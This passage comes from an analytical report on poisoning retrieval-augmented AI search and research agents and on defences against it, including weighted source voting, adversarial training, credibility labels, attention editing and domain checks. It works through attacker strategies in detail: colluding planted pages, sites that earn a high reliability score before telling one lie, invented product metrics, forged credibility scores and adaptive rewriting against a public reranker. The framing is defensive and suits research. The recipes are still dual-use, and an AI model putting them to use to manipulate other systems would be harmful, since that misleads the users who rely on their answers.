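RA-RAG did about as well as a system given every source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. This was possible because the unreliable sources did not cooperate. Each picked its wrong answer at random from nine possibilities, so with seven unreliable sources, the correct answer received an average of 1.5 votes per question, while any particular wrong answer received only about 0.43. The correct answer therefore won most of the early votes, and the algorithm could identify the sources that had given it.

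If the seven liars had coordinated on one wrong answer per question, that answer would have received about 3.8 votes on average. The first round would then have accepted mostly false answers and rated the liars reliable, and later rounds would have reinforced the mistake. Hwang and colleagues did not test colluding sources.

The method also worked on real sources whose statements fact-checkers had judged. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175 (the true figure was 0.165), another's at 0.539 (0.606), and that of a breaking-news account on X at 0.660 (0.738). It correctly judged 93 to 95 per cent of the politicians' statements, because there was plenty of public information about them, but only 79.5 per cent of the account's posts, because few other sources covered such recent news. Hwang and colleagues expect similar difficulty with specialised topics.

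### From a share of the documents to a share of the weight

When every document has one vote and all the honest ones support the truth, the attacker must control at least half of the documents to stop it from winning. Weights change this condition. Let *H* be the total weight of the sources that support the truth and *A* the total weight of the sources that the attacker controls. The truth wins if *H* > *A*, or equivalently if

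*A* / (*A* + *H*) < ½.

Under the log-odds rule, the number of documents no longer matters in itself. A source rated 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, while two sources rated 0.9 have a combined weight of 4.39. An attacker who controls only the source rated 0.99 therefore wins with 51 per cent of the weight, despite having a third of the sources. An attacker with eleven pages rated 0.6 loses to one honest source rated 0.99, because the pages have only 49 per cent of the weight even though they are 92 per cent of the sources.

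Xiang and colleagues' condition changes in the same way. The correct answer's lead, measured in weight, must exceed the total weight of any sources the attacker can add. Taking over an existing source reduces the lead by twice that source's weight, because the weight moves from the correct answer to the false one. To withstand the takeover of any one source, a system therefore needs a lead of more than twice its largest source weight. The more heavily it relies on one source, the less often it will have that lead.

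A version of ReliabilityRAG for larger collections retrieves 50 documents and gives each one 10 per cent less weight than the one ranked above it. The system draws 20 samples of two documents, picking heavier documents more often, answers the question from each sample and then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. In one test the researchers planted up to 20 of the 50 documents, starting from the bottom of the ranking, and accuracy held up far better than RobustRAG's. But the bottom 20 documents together carry less than 4 per cent of the weight, while the top seven carry 52 per cent.

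In this design, an attacker can be dangerous with well under half of the weight. If the attacker's share is *s*, a sample contains no planted document with probability (1 − *s*)². Assuming one planted document spoils a sample, most samples are clean only while *s* is below about 29 per cent. An attacker exceeds that share with the top four documents, but would need 39 from the bottom.

Shen and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. When one document contained a hidden command, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions stayed at 68.6 per cent if that document ranked last and fell to 60.8 per cent if it ranked first. Shen and colleagues regard this as acceptable because the first position is the hardest to reach. But an attacker can avoid that difficulty by editing a public page that already ranks highly.

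RA-RAG also concentrates influence in a few sources. To save time, it consults sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stops once it has answers from four. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the text it processed by 99.1 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent. But one person who controlled three highly rated sources could decide the answer, despite the other 997.

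### Three pages against one

Even a limit on the attacker's share of the weight assumes that the system has added up the weights correctly. Suppose three web pages, each rated 0.7, say that a supplement is safe, and a source rated 0.9 says that it is not. A rating of 0.7 has a weight of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the three pages total 2.54, which outweighs the single source's 2.20. If the four sources err independently, this result is correct, and the supplement is safe with a probability of 59 per cent.

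If one person wrote all three pages, they amount to one opinion and should get a combined weight of 0.85, which makes the probability that the supplement is safe 21 per cent. That weight is right for an honest author who is sometimes mistaken. An attacker's pages should get less weight, and none if the attacker would make the same claim whether or not it was true.

A system usually can't be sure who wrote the pages, but it can estimate the chance that they have a common author. Call this chance *c*, judged before reading what the pages claim. Pages with one author are all right 70 per cent of the time and all wrong 30 per cent of the time. Independent pages are all right 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of the time and all wrong only 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time. The combined weight of three pages that agree is therefore

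log { [0.7*c* + 0.343(1 − *c*)] / [0.3*c* + 0.027(1 − *c*)] }.

| Chance of a common author | Combined weight | Probability that the three pages are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.54 | 59% |
| 5% | 2.18 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.94 | 44% |
| 25% | 1.51 | 34% |
| 50% | 1.16 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.85 | 21% |

A 5 per cent chance that the three pages share an author is enough to make the single source more likely to be right. Three independent pages hardly ever make the same mistake, so even a small chance of a common author accounts for much of the risk that all three are wrong. A system that simply adds weights implicitly treats this chance as zero.

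None of the three defences checks for a common author. RobustRAG counts two passages by the same person as two votes. In ReliabilityRAG, planted pages form a consistent group as long as they don't contradict each other. RA-RAG recognises reworded versions of the same answer, but only to add up the weights of the sources that gave them. Language models that read the documents directly are no safer, since a second copy of a table can override their usual preference for a government source.

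### Earning a score on easy questions

If a system learns to give more weight to sources that agree with others, an attacker can earn a high weight by publishing accurate answers and then use it to make one lie credible. Most test questions have widely published answers, so a site that copies them from an encyclopedia will match the accepted answer almost every time.

An attacker could run two sites that copy the correct answer to 199 of 200 test questions and give the same false answer to the remaining one. Even if other sources outvote them on that question, each site's estimated reliability is 99.5 per cent. An honest specialist that researches its own answers and is right 90 per cent of the time would look less reliable than either site.

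How much this helps the attacker depends on how the system converts reliability into weight. Under the log-odds rule, each of the attacker's sites has a weight of 5.29, and an honest source with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so the two sites outvote four such sources by 10.59 to 8.79. Under RA-RAG's rule with six sources, each planted site has a weight of 4.97 and each honest source 4.40, so the two sites lose to the same four sources by 9.94 to 17.60. An attacker can exploit the log-odds rule because it places no upper limit on a source's weight, whereas RA-RAG's linear rule limits the weight a source can gain from a perfect record.

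RA-RAG also gives an attacker some influence over the test, because it generates the questions from the sources' own documents. If the attacker's two sites publish dozens of pages about an invented person, the software may turn those pages into questions such as where the person was born. Only those two sites have an answer, so theirs is accepted and raises both sites' scores. The designers could reduce this problem by using only questions that several established sources answer, but the system would then learn little about sources that specialise in obscure subjects.

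These weaknesses follow from the steps of the algorithm, and the experiments by Hwang and colleagues don't measure how often an attacker could exploit them. The researchers do mention a similar danger. RA-RAG calculates its scores in advance, so if someone hacks a reliable account, it keeps its high weight until the next update.

### A false claim with more and more support

To find out how research agents respond to apparent agreement, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a test called HAE-GEO. The agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 ordinary web pages, to which the researchers added 770 poisoned pages promoting invented brands. Each false claim came in three versions, and every version used the same number of pages:

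- Asserted: the page simply makes the claim, typically in a personal or community post.
- Camouflaged: the claim appears naturally in a buying guide, ranking or review.
- Apparently corroborated: the page adds ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback that seem to confirm the claim.

The researchers tested ten language models, once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning about poisoned pages. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to decide which pages to open. The researchers counted a model as fooled if it saw a page naming an invented brand and then recommended that brand, even weakly. They counted an agent as having checked a brand only if it searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that was not part of the attack. They counted a recovery if an agent provisionally accepted a brand, checked it in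 this way, and then left it out of its final recommendations.

The table shows the averages for the ten models. The last two columns come from the runs with a warning.

| Version of the false claim | Fooled, ordinary instructions | Fooled, with warning | Checked | Recovered after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 43% | 29% | 17.1% | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Camouflaged | 48% | 36% | 17.1% | 6 of 9 (66.7%) |
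| Apparently corroborated | 51% | 39% | 17.2% | 2 of 3 (66.7%) |

Claims that appeared to be corroborated fooled the agents more often than claims that were merely asserted, by eight to ten points. They reduced the agents' ability to recognise bad evidence by more. A separate language model graded this ability from 0 to 2, and under ordinary instructions the average grade fell from 1.02 for asserted claims to 0.33 for seemingly corroborated ones.

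Without the warning, agents checked a brand in about 2 per cent of runs. The warning raised this to 17 per cent for every version of the claim, so less checking doesn't explain the higher failure rate for corroborated claims. Bi and colleagues suggest that checking changes an agent's conclusion less often when a claim seems well supported. The recovery figures give this some support, but they cover only 23 cases, too few to establish it. A check may also find nothing, since no honest page mentions an invented brand.

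The rates varied widely between models. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the invented brand in 30 per cent of runs when the claim was asserted and 52 per cent when it was corroborated. Qwen3.8-27B was fooled most often by camouflaged claims. The warning cut Kimi-K3's rate for corroborated claims from 36 to 19 per cent but changed GPT-5.6-sol's rates by four points at most.

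Letting a model reason before answering helped in both models tested. For Qwen3.8-27B with the warning, it lowered the overall rate from 43.3 to 23.5 per cent. The warning also made agents use about 25 per cent more text per question and lowered the graded usefulness of answers from all ten models, though by at most 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 2.

### The Apollo-9 fitness tracker

A consumer-protection television programme demonstrated the same weakness in real chatbots in March 2026. According to Bi and colleagues, who cite the *South China Morning Post*, its investigators invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and spread fabricated expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet.

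The question did not name the Apollo-9, so the invented product had to compete with real trackers. Still, this single demonstration doesn't show how often such a campaign would succeed. It also doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of visibility, since more pages give a chatbot more chances to find the product. A fair comparison would be to publish the same number of pages about another invented product, all openly written by one person.

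Planting several pages that agree with each other does not always work. Luo and colleagues built a small artificial web about 20 types of product, with 18 honest pages for each, and added three pages on three different sites that openly promoted the third-best product. Three models working as research agents read the planted pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but never made the promoted product their top choice. When the researchers cut the honest pages from 18 to six, the models chose it 6 per cent of the time.

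The honest pages in that experiment reviewed the promoted product and showed that others were better, but nobody had written an honest review of the Apollo-9. False agreement, like other planted claims, seems to work best when no honest source covers the subject. The number of planted pages may matter less, as Zhu and colleagues also found when they gave research agents several misleading documents instead of one.

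### How to test independence

Counting websites is the simplest test, and Luo and colleagues measured how easily an attacker can defeat it. In their main attack, one planted page introduced an invented measure of quality, and two others said that the attacker's product scored well on it. The agents searched for the new measure and found the attacker's pages. They picked the product as their top choice in 16 per cent of runs with the full set of honest pages and 28 per cent with the reduced set. The attacker did not need to contradict the honest reviews, because none of them discussed the invented measure.

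Pages that an agent finds by searching for an unfamiliar term will mention it, so they don't independently confirm that the term matters. The researchers therefore had the agent keep track of terms that only one site had mentioned. If the agent searched for such a term, the system labelled the results as having a single origin and told the agent not to base its conclusion on them alone. In tests with two models, this lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0 to 15.0 per cent without reducing accuracy when there was no attack. When the attacker also put the invented measure on a second site, the defence lowered the success rate only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent, which could easily be chance.

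A stricter instruction told the agent to accept only claims that several independent sources supported. It worked better, reducing the original attack's success from 20.0 to 8.8 per cent. But it also made the agent reluctant to recommend anything. Without an attack, it chose the best product in 86.2 per cent of runs, down from 100 per cent.

Luo and colleagues suggest stronger tests of independence, such as checking for links between publishers, each page's history and the date a claim first appeared. Three pages that appear on new sites in the same hour probably have a common origin, but real news also appears on many sites within an hour, often because the sites all copied one agency. An attacker can avoid suspicion by spreading publication over several weeks or paying for posts from established accounts on unrelated sites.

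Shared mistakes are another clue that one source copied the other. Two accurate sources agree most of the time even if they are independent, so shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying. Suppose that two sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that every question has nine equally likely wrong answers. If they are independent, they will give the same wrong answer to 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 per cent of questions, or about one in 900. If one copies the other, they will do so on 10 per cent. In a test of 200 questions, they would share an average of 20 mistakes if one copied the other, compared with about 0.2 if they were independent.

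This test would catch careless copying, including by honest sites that repeat each other's errors. It would miss an attacker whose sites answer everything correctly except the question that matters, and it can't assess new sites with no record. Comparing the wording of pages finds exact copies but can miss rewritten ones.

Since tests of independence are unreliable, a system could assume that agreeing pages share an origin, and count them only once, until it has evidence to the contrary. If the pages are in fact independent, this makes the system less accurate, and how much less depends on what other evidence there is. Suppose that in the example of three pages at 0.7 and one source at 0.9, all four are honest and independent. Adding up all the weights gives the right answer 91 per cent of the time, and counting the three pages as one gives it 90 per cent of the time. With seven independent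 sources at 0.6 and no stronger one, a majority vote is right 71 per cent of the time, but counting them as one source is right only 60 per cent of the time. The loss is larger on subjects without a stronger source, which is also where planted pages face the least opposition.

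## Training and modifying models to resist misleading sources

Comparing sources helps little when planted pages are the only ones on a subject. Developers can also change the language model itself so that misleading documents influence it less. They can train the model on false documents until it resists them, or supply credibility scores and make the model use them. Fine-tuning made one small model much less responsive to repetition, which shows that training can change how a model treats evidence.

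### What adversarial training minimises

Adversarial training means training a model on examples built to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is an input, such as a question with its documents, *y* is the correct answer, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. *A* is the set of allowed attacks, and *a*(*x*) is the input after attack *a*. The loss *L* measures the model's error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For each example, the developer finds the attack that causes the greatest loss. E averages these losses over the training examples, and training adjusts *θ* to lower the average.

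Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with no attack, 0.6 when an attacker adds an irrelevant page and 0.2 when the attacker adds a false one. The losses, which are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. Training uses the false page because it produces the highest loss.

The protection depends on which attacks *A* contains. Early research on adversarial training focused on images, where an allowed attack might change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. That limit is a single number, and it defines the whole set. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after such changes, so the correct answer stays the same.

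Persuasive documents have no such limit. The amount of change is a poor guide to which documents belong in the set, because changing one date can make a page false and rewriting every sentence can leave it true. Software also can't search every possible document for the most damaging one, so it can only pick the worst of those it has generated. Some new documents should change the model's answer, such as an accurate report that a company has appointed a new chief executive. In practice, researchers replace *A* with something they can produce, such as passages with one name swapped or passages rewritten by another language model.

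### Early results in fact-checking

Most of the training methods in Liu and colleagues' survey address misleading patterns that fact-checking models learn from their training data, such as treating "did not" as a sign of a false claim. One method gives less weight to training examples in which such a phrase predicts the verdict. It raised accuracy by 3.3 points on the set of claims designed to expose this problem. Two related methods gained more than 7.5 points. CLEVER trains one model on claims alone and another on claims with evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's to leave mainly the contribution of the evidence. It beat several of the other methods by at least 5.85 points.

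The survey describes two defences against attacks on evidence, but neither teaches a model to reject a false page. One improves the search so that irrelevant pages don't crowd out useful ones. The other trains models on evidence with details removed, so that they learn to detect when the evidence is insufficient. This training improved their performance on that task by up to 16.8 points.

### Training on false documents

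In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a model to resist false evidence. They took Wikipedia passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. The model, FiD, converts each passage into numbers and uses them to write an answer. They added a small classifier that labels each passage as original or altered, and trained it together with FiD. Learning to classify passages changes how FiD represents them, which helps it ignore altered ones when it answers.

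They also gave the classifier's labels to GPT-3.5 in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Passages altered (approximate) | FiD | FiD with classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

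The classifier recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. When about a quarter of the passages were altered, 95.8 per cent of the passages it flagged had been altered, but it missed 35 per cent of the altered ones. At the highest level of alteration, GPT-3.5 did better with no documents (36.8 per cent) than with documents and the classifier.

Swapping names also leaves clues that a passage has been altered. One altered passage gave the founder of Victoria's Secret a new surname but left his wife's unchanged, and 27.5 per cent of a sample had such mismatches. Hong and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite passages for training and the more capable GPT-4 rewrite passages for testing. FiD's average gain on Natural Questions dropped from 4.7 points with swapped names to 1.3 with rewritten passages, though the gain on another dataset was 5.6. The researchers concluded that a model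 must train on both kinds of alteration to resist both.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, came closer to the mathematical definition. They prepared four versions of each question. One had only a correct passage, and the others each added one of the following: a related passage without the answer, an unrelated passage, or a passage with a false answer. At each step, they trained the model on the version with the largest loss and added a penalty for any gap between the largest and smallest losses. The model also learned to identify which version it had received.

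The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 2 7B after different kinds of training.

| Training | Correct passage only | Plus unrelated passage | Plus related passage | Plus false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Correct passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| All four versions | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Fang and colleagues' full method | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

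Most of the improvement over training on correct passages came from including all four versions. The rest of the method, including the focus on the worst version, added 2.5 points on average.

The false passage in these tests was an altered copy of a correct one, and another correct passage was always present. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have to guess, so a score of 82.1 per cent means it had some way to distinguish them. It may have already known the answer or noticed signs of the alteration. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do if the only passage on a subject were false.

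### A 2026 defence for AI search

Website owners now use generative engine optimisation (GEO), rewriting pages so that AI search services are more likely to cite them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defence against malicious uses of GEO. In the paper's tests, the attacker adds features such as statistics, citations and authoritative wording to a page without changing its facts.

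GEO Defender reranks search results and gives the answering model a short set of rules for using sources. A small model reranks the results before the answering model reads them. It is trained to place both the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten version of the original. An extra training term discourages it from changing the order of the two honest pages. A language model writes the rules after comparing cases in which the defence worked with cases in which it failed. The rules cover warning signs, signs that a page is honest, and the need to keep enough evidence for an answer. The answering model receives them in its prompt, so its parameters do not change.

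The researchers collected ten web pages for each of 100 questions and rewrote one page per question with seven GEO methods. They built the defence from only 36 cases, which covered 12 questions and three of the methods. They then tested it on 616 cases, which covered the other 88 questions and all seven methods. The results are averages over five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

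| Defence | Answers that cited the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages, compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

With the defence, none of the five models cited the rewritten page more than 7.8 per cent of the time. The quality of the answers hardly changed, according to a language model that compared them with answers written without an attack. GEO Defender also protected against the four attack methods that were not used in its training. Results for two of these were similar to those for the methods used in training, while results for the other two varied more between models.

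The reranker did much of this by itself. On GPT-5.5, it cut citations of the rewritten page from 45.5 to 10.1 per cent and raised citations of honest pages from 89.7 to 98.8 per cent of the normal number. The written rules alone were about as effective against the attack (10.4 per cent), but they reduced citations of honest pages to 78.0 per cent of normal.

These are strong results against a particular style of writing, but they don't show that GEO Defender can resist false claims. The test counted an attack as successful if the rewritten page was cited, and that page had the same facts as the original. The reranker therefore learned to recognise optimised presentation, and it may not detect a false page written in plain prose. It may also demote a health agency's accurate page if the agency has hired a consultant to optimise it. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation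 differ in intent rather than technique. The 94.1 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the reranker demotes accurate pages that have been optimised, because the researchers didn't alter the honest pages.

### Teaching a model to follow credibility labels

A model can rely on credibility ratings supplied by something else instead of having to recognise false documents itself. Pan and colleagues call this credibility-aware generation. To create training examples, they split documents into passages or sentences and used a retriever to label each piece's credibility as high, medium or low, according to its relevance to the question. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They fine-tuned smaller models on about 15,000 examples to produce such explanations.

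For testing, they used a broader definition of credibility:

credibility = min(relevance adjusted for age, reliability of the source).

A page gets a high label only if it is relevant, recent enough and from a reliable source. One test had 480 four-option multiple-choice questions about the news. The researchers mixed genuine articles with fake ones that language models had written. The table shows the percentage of questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly.

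| Use of labels | Half the articles fake | Three-quarters fake |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| Labels, no special training | 51.5 | 31.5 |
| Labels and training | 67.9 | 61.3 |

Training nearly doubled the model's accuracy in the harder test. The training labels had measured only relevance, so the improvement also carried over to a new kind of label. But the researchers knew which articles were fake and always gave them the lowest label, so the test measures how well a model uses accurate labels.

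### Reducing attention to low-rated documents

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a model use credibility scores without retraining it. The method changes the model's attention heads (Llama 3 8B has 1,024), which determine how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others.

1. The researchers take 100 questions, each with several true documents and one false one, and measure how likely the model is to give the false answer.
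2. They block attention to the false document in one head at a time. If the false answer becomes much less likely, that head was helping to produce it.
3. They rank the heads by this effect and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to modify.
4. For a new question, software rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the chosen heads, it multiplies the attention given to each document by its rescaled score, then adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1.

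The rescaled score is

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Documents with scores of 2, 6 and 10 therefore get factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The rest of the prompt, including the question, keeps a factor of 1.

The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly when given four retrieved documents and one false one. Without the false document, it answered 33.1% correctly on Natural Questions and 64.3% on TriviaQA. "Ideal" scores are 10 for every retrieved document and 1 for the false one. In the other columns, GPT-3.5 read the documents and assigned the scores.

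| Method | Natural Questions, ideal scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's scores | TriviaQA, ideal scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.0 | 16.0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Scores in the prompt | 29.9 | 24.2 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Removing low-rated documents | – | 26.6 | – | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 36.9 | 30.7 | 64.4 | 62.2 |

With ideal scores, CrAM undid all the damage on both datasets, and on Natural Questions it did better than the model had without the false document. Deng and colleagues suggest it did better because some false documents mentioned the correct answer in order to deny it. Choosing the right heads was important, since modifying all of them gave only 22.4 per cent on Natural Questions.

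When both used Llama 2 13B, CrAM also did better than credibility-aware generation with one, two or three false documents. However, like editing a model's activations, CrAM requires access to the model's internals.

### What happens when the score is forged

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report testing forged scores, but their results and formulas give some idea of how dangerous they could be.

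Models trained in credibility-aware generation rely heavily on the labels. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with ones that marked exactly the passages needed for the answer. With the same passages, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 34.0 to 62.6 per cent. If better labels can help that much, a "high" label on a planted page could probably do serious harm. The credibility formula offers some protection, because a forged source can't raise the label of an old or irrelevant page, but attackers already write pages that match the question, and they can put a recent date on them.

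In CrAM, a small forgery can have a large effect because the rescaling depends on the other documents. The table shows the formula applied to four genuine pages and one planted page.

| Honest pages' scores | Planted page's score | Honest pages after rescaling | Planted page after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

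In the last row, the planted page's two-point lead makes the chosen heads give no attention to any honest page. These heads also do the most to turn false documents into false answers. Dividing each score by 10 would leave the honest pages at 0.8 and still reduce a planted page with a score of 1 to 0.1. If the planted page ties with the honest ones at 10, CrAM's formula divides zero by zero. A system that handled the tie by leaving attention unchanged would do no better than one without a defence.

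Even so, CrAM could be worth using if forgery is uncommon. With ideal credibility scores, it reached 36.9 per cent on Natural Questions, against 16.0 per cent with no defence. If every forged score led to a wrong answer, CrAM would still beat no defence as long as attackers forged the scores of fewer than about 57 per cent of the false documents.

### Whether attacks resemble the training examples

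Training without credibility scores is useful only if a model that resists its developers' false documents also resists those of attackers. Some evidence suggests it can. Hong and colleagues' classifier, trained on one set of questions, still helped on another. But they trained a separate model for each share of altered passages and tested it at a similar share, while real attackers choose how many pages to plant. GEO Defender worked on unfamiliar methods, though these all rewrote pages to win citations. Attackers can also use methods that are missing from these training sets, such as misleading selections of true facts or an invented measure of product quality.

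None of the five studies of training and attention described here includes the harder test of an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Fang and colleagues' method selects the worst of four prepared inputs, but nobody in the study writes new documents to defeat the trained model. An adaptive attack would be easy to set up against GEO Defender, whose code is public. The attacker could repeatedly rewrite a page and keep the version that the reranker places highest. Wu and colleagues' attack on fact-checkers uses a similar loop.

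Adaptive attackers have weakened other kinds of defence, such as Guo's test for laundered citations. Developers could run the attacker's loop during training and add each successful page to the training set. This would come closer to the maximum in the definition, but it would still cover only the pages that the attack software could find.

### Whether falsehood shows in the text

A false document may contradict itself or something the model knows. If it does neither, the model has to judge it by other features of the text, which may have nothing to do with whether the document is true.

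In Hong and colleagues' tests with passages rewritten by GPT-4, the classifier found 63 to 69 per cent of the altered passages, and about 97 per cent of the passages it flagged had been altered. But language models wrote the altered passages, under instructions to change the style, while the originals came from Wikipedia. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise machine-written text. If so, it would wrongly flag accurate pages written with AI and miss lies written by people. A fairer test would also have the same language model rewrite passages without changing their facts, and check whether the classifier flagged them.

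Some falsehoods, such as a wrong opening year for a little-known bridge, may leave no trace in the text at all.

### The cost of rejecting true evidence

A defence must also let the model accept true evidence. Training did well by this measure in the published tests. Hong and colleagues' classifier lowered accuracy on unaltered passages by only 0.1 points on Natural Questions, and Fang and colleagues' method improved accuracy when the only passage was correct. Warnings and verification prompts have sometimes lowered accuracy much more. But these tests used Wikipedia passages about questions with settled answers, many of which the model could probably have answered without the passages. A harder case is a true document that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as a report of yesterday's election result.

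False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. About a quarter of the passages in Hong and colleagues' test were altered, and their figures imply that the classifier flagged roughly 1 per cent of the unaltered ones. If only one page in 1,000 were false, a classifier working at those rates on 100,000 pages would catch about 65 of the 100 false pages and flag about 965 true ones. Discarding every flagged page would remove about 15 true pages for each false one. A flag would raise the chance that a page is false from 0.1 to about 6 per cent, which justifies a second look or a lower weight but not removal.

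Adversarial training can make a model too suspicious, because by definition it assumes an attack on every question where one would do harm. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled 10 per cent of its products, and each recall has a genuine notice online. An attacker can write an identical notice about any other product. Training against the worst case adds a false notice for every product that has not been recalled, so only 10 per cent of the notices in training are true. A model that sees only the text of a notice then does best by giving it a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is the same as ignoring it.

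If the attacker in fact targets only one in 1,000 of the other products, 99 per cent of notices are true, and the trained model will dismiss warnings that people need. Developers could instead train the model with false notices at that rate, but it would then believe the genuine notices and the attacker's equally firmly.

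## Checking who published a source and whether it can be trusted

A genuine recall notice and a forged one can have the same wording, so a model can't tell them apart from the text alone, but it could if given the publisher of each one. The publisher is part of a document's provenance, which also includes where it was published and whether anyone has changed it since. "Provenance check" can refer to any of four questions, and each needs a different tool.

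| Question | Tool | What the tool cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this? | Domain verification | Who wrote a particular passage on the site |
| Has anyone altered it? | Digital signatures and content credentials | Whether the original was accurate |
| How reliable is the publisher? | Ratings and background checks | Whether this claim is one of the publisher's errors |
| Is this claim true? | Claim-level fact-checking | The truth of a claim on which no independent evidence exists |

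Knowing who published a source doesn't settle whether its claims are true. A manufacturer can sign a false safety claim, and safety information from an anonymous blogger can be accurate.

### Matching a website to its owner

When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a certificate confirming that it has reached the domain in the address bar. Most certificates don't confirm which organisation owns the domain, so a scammer who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. An identity check needs to link the domain to an organisation, for example through a list of official domains. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to measure how often AI search services cite political parties' own websites. The software checked whether the domain in each citation was on the party's list.

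Checking a page's domain can expose copies that checking its content would miss. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) gives the example of Doppelganger, an influence operation that created more than 700 fake news sites in the style of real ones. A system that judged pages by layout and writing might score the copies as highly as the originals. Software has also made copying easy. The security firm Netcraft counted 100,000 AI-generated sites impersonating almost 200 brands in 2025, according to McCarty Carino (2026).

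The check has to establish whether the domain belongs to the organisation named on the page, because a reputable domain is not enough. Techlicious reports that when Netcraft asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top result was a phishing page on Google's free website service. A reputation check would have passed the page because the domain belonged to Google, but a comparison with Wells Fargo's own domains would have rejected it.

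### Fake shops in chatbots' answers

A test of shopping advice, published in November 2026, shows where identity checks could help. Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, which other retailers sold them, and which regional sites the brands had. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September, according to the Russian-language report *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026).

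Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned domain. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's, or about 9 per cent overall. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57 per cent of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34 per cent included it without comment and only 9 per cent warned against it. Roughly one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

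Chatbots gave risky web addresses most often when asked about international delivery and regional sites, in 16 per cent of answers. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's goods were authentic. If Stüssy published a machine-readable list of its official domains, a chatbot could check it before calling any site official.

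An identity check would miss some of what Podqi counted, such as shops that sell counterfeits under their own names and so aren't impersonating anyone. The news reports don't give separate figures for impersonators, counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains, so it is unclear how many of the risky answers the check would remove. If applied too strictly, the check would also exclude honest independent shops that stock the brand. A chatbot could avoid this by using the list only to decide whether to call a shop official.

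The test used prepared questions, so it doesn't show how many real shoppers reached these sites or lost money. The risky share also fell from 12 to 7 per cent between the two rounds, and Podqi has a commercial interest in finding a problem. But the Stüssy error is clear without the percentages, and a simple lookup could have prevented it.

### A false comment on a genuine site

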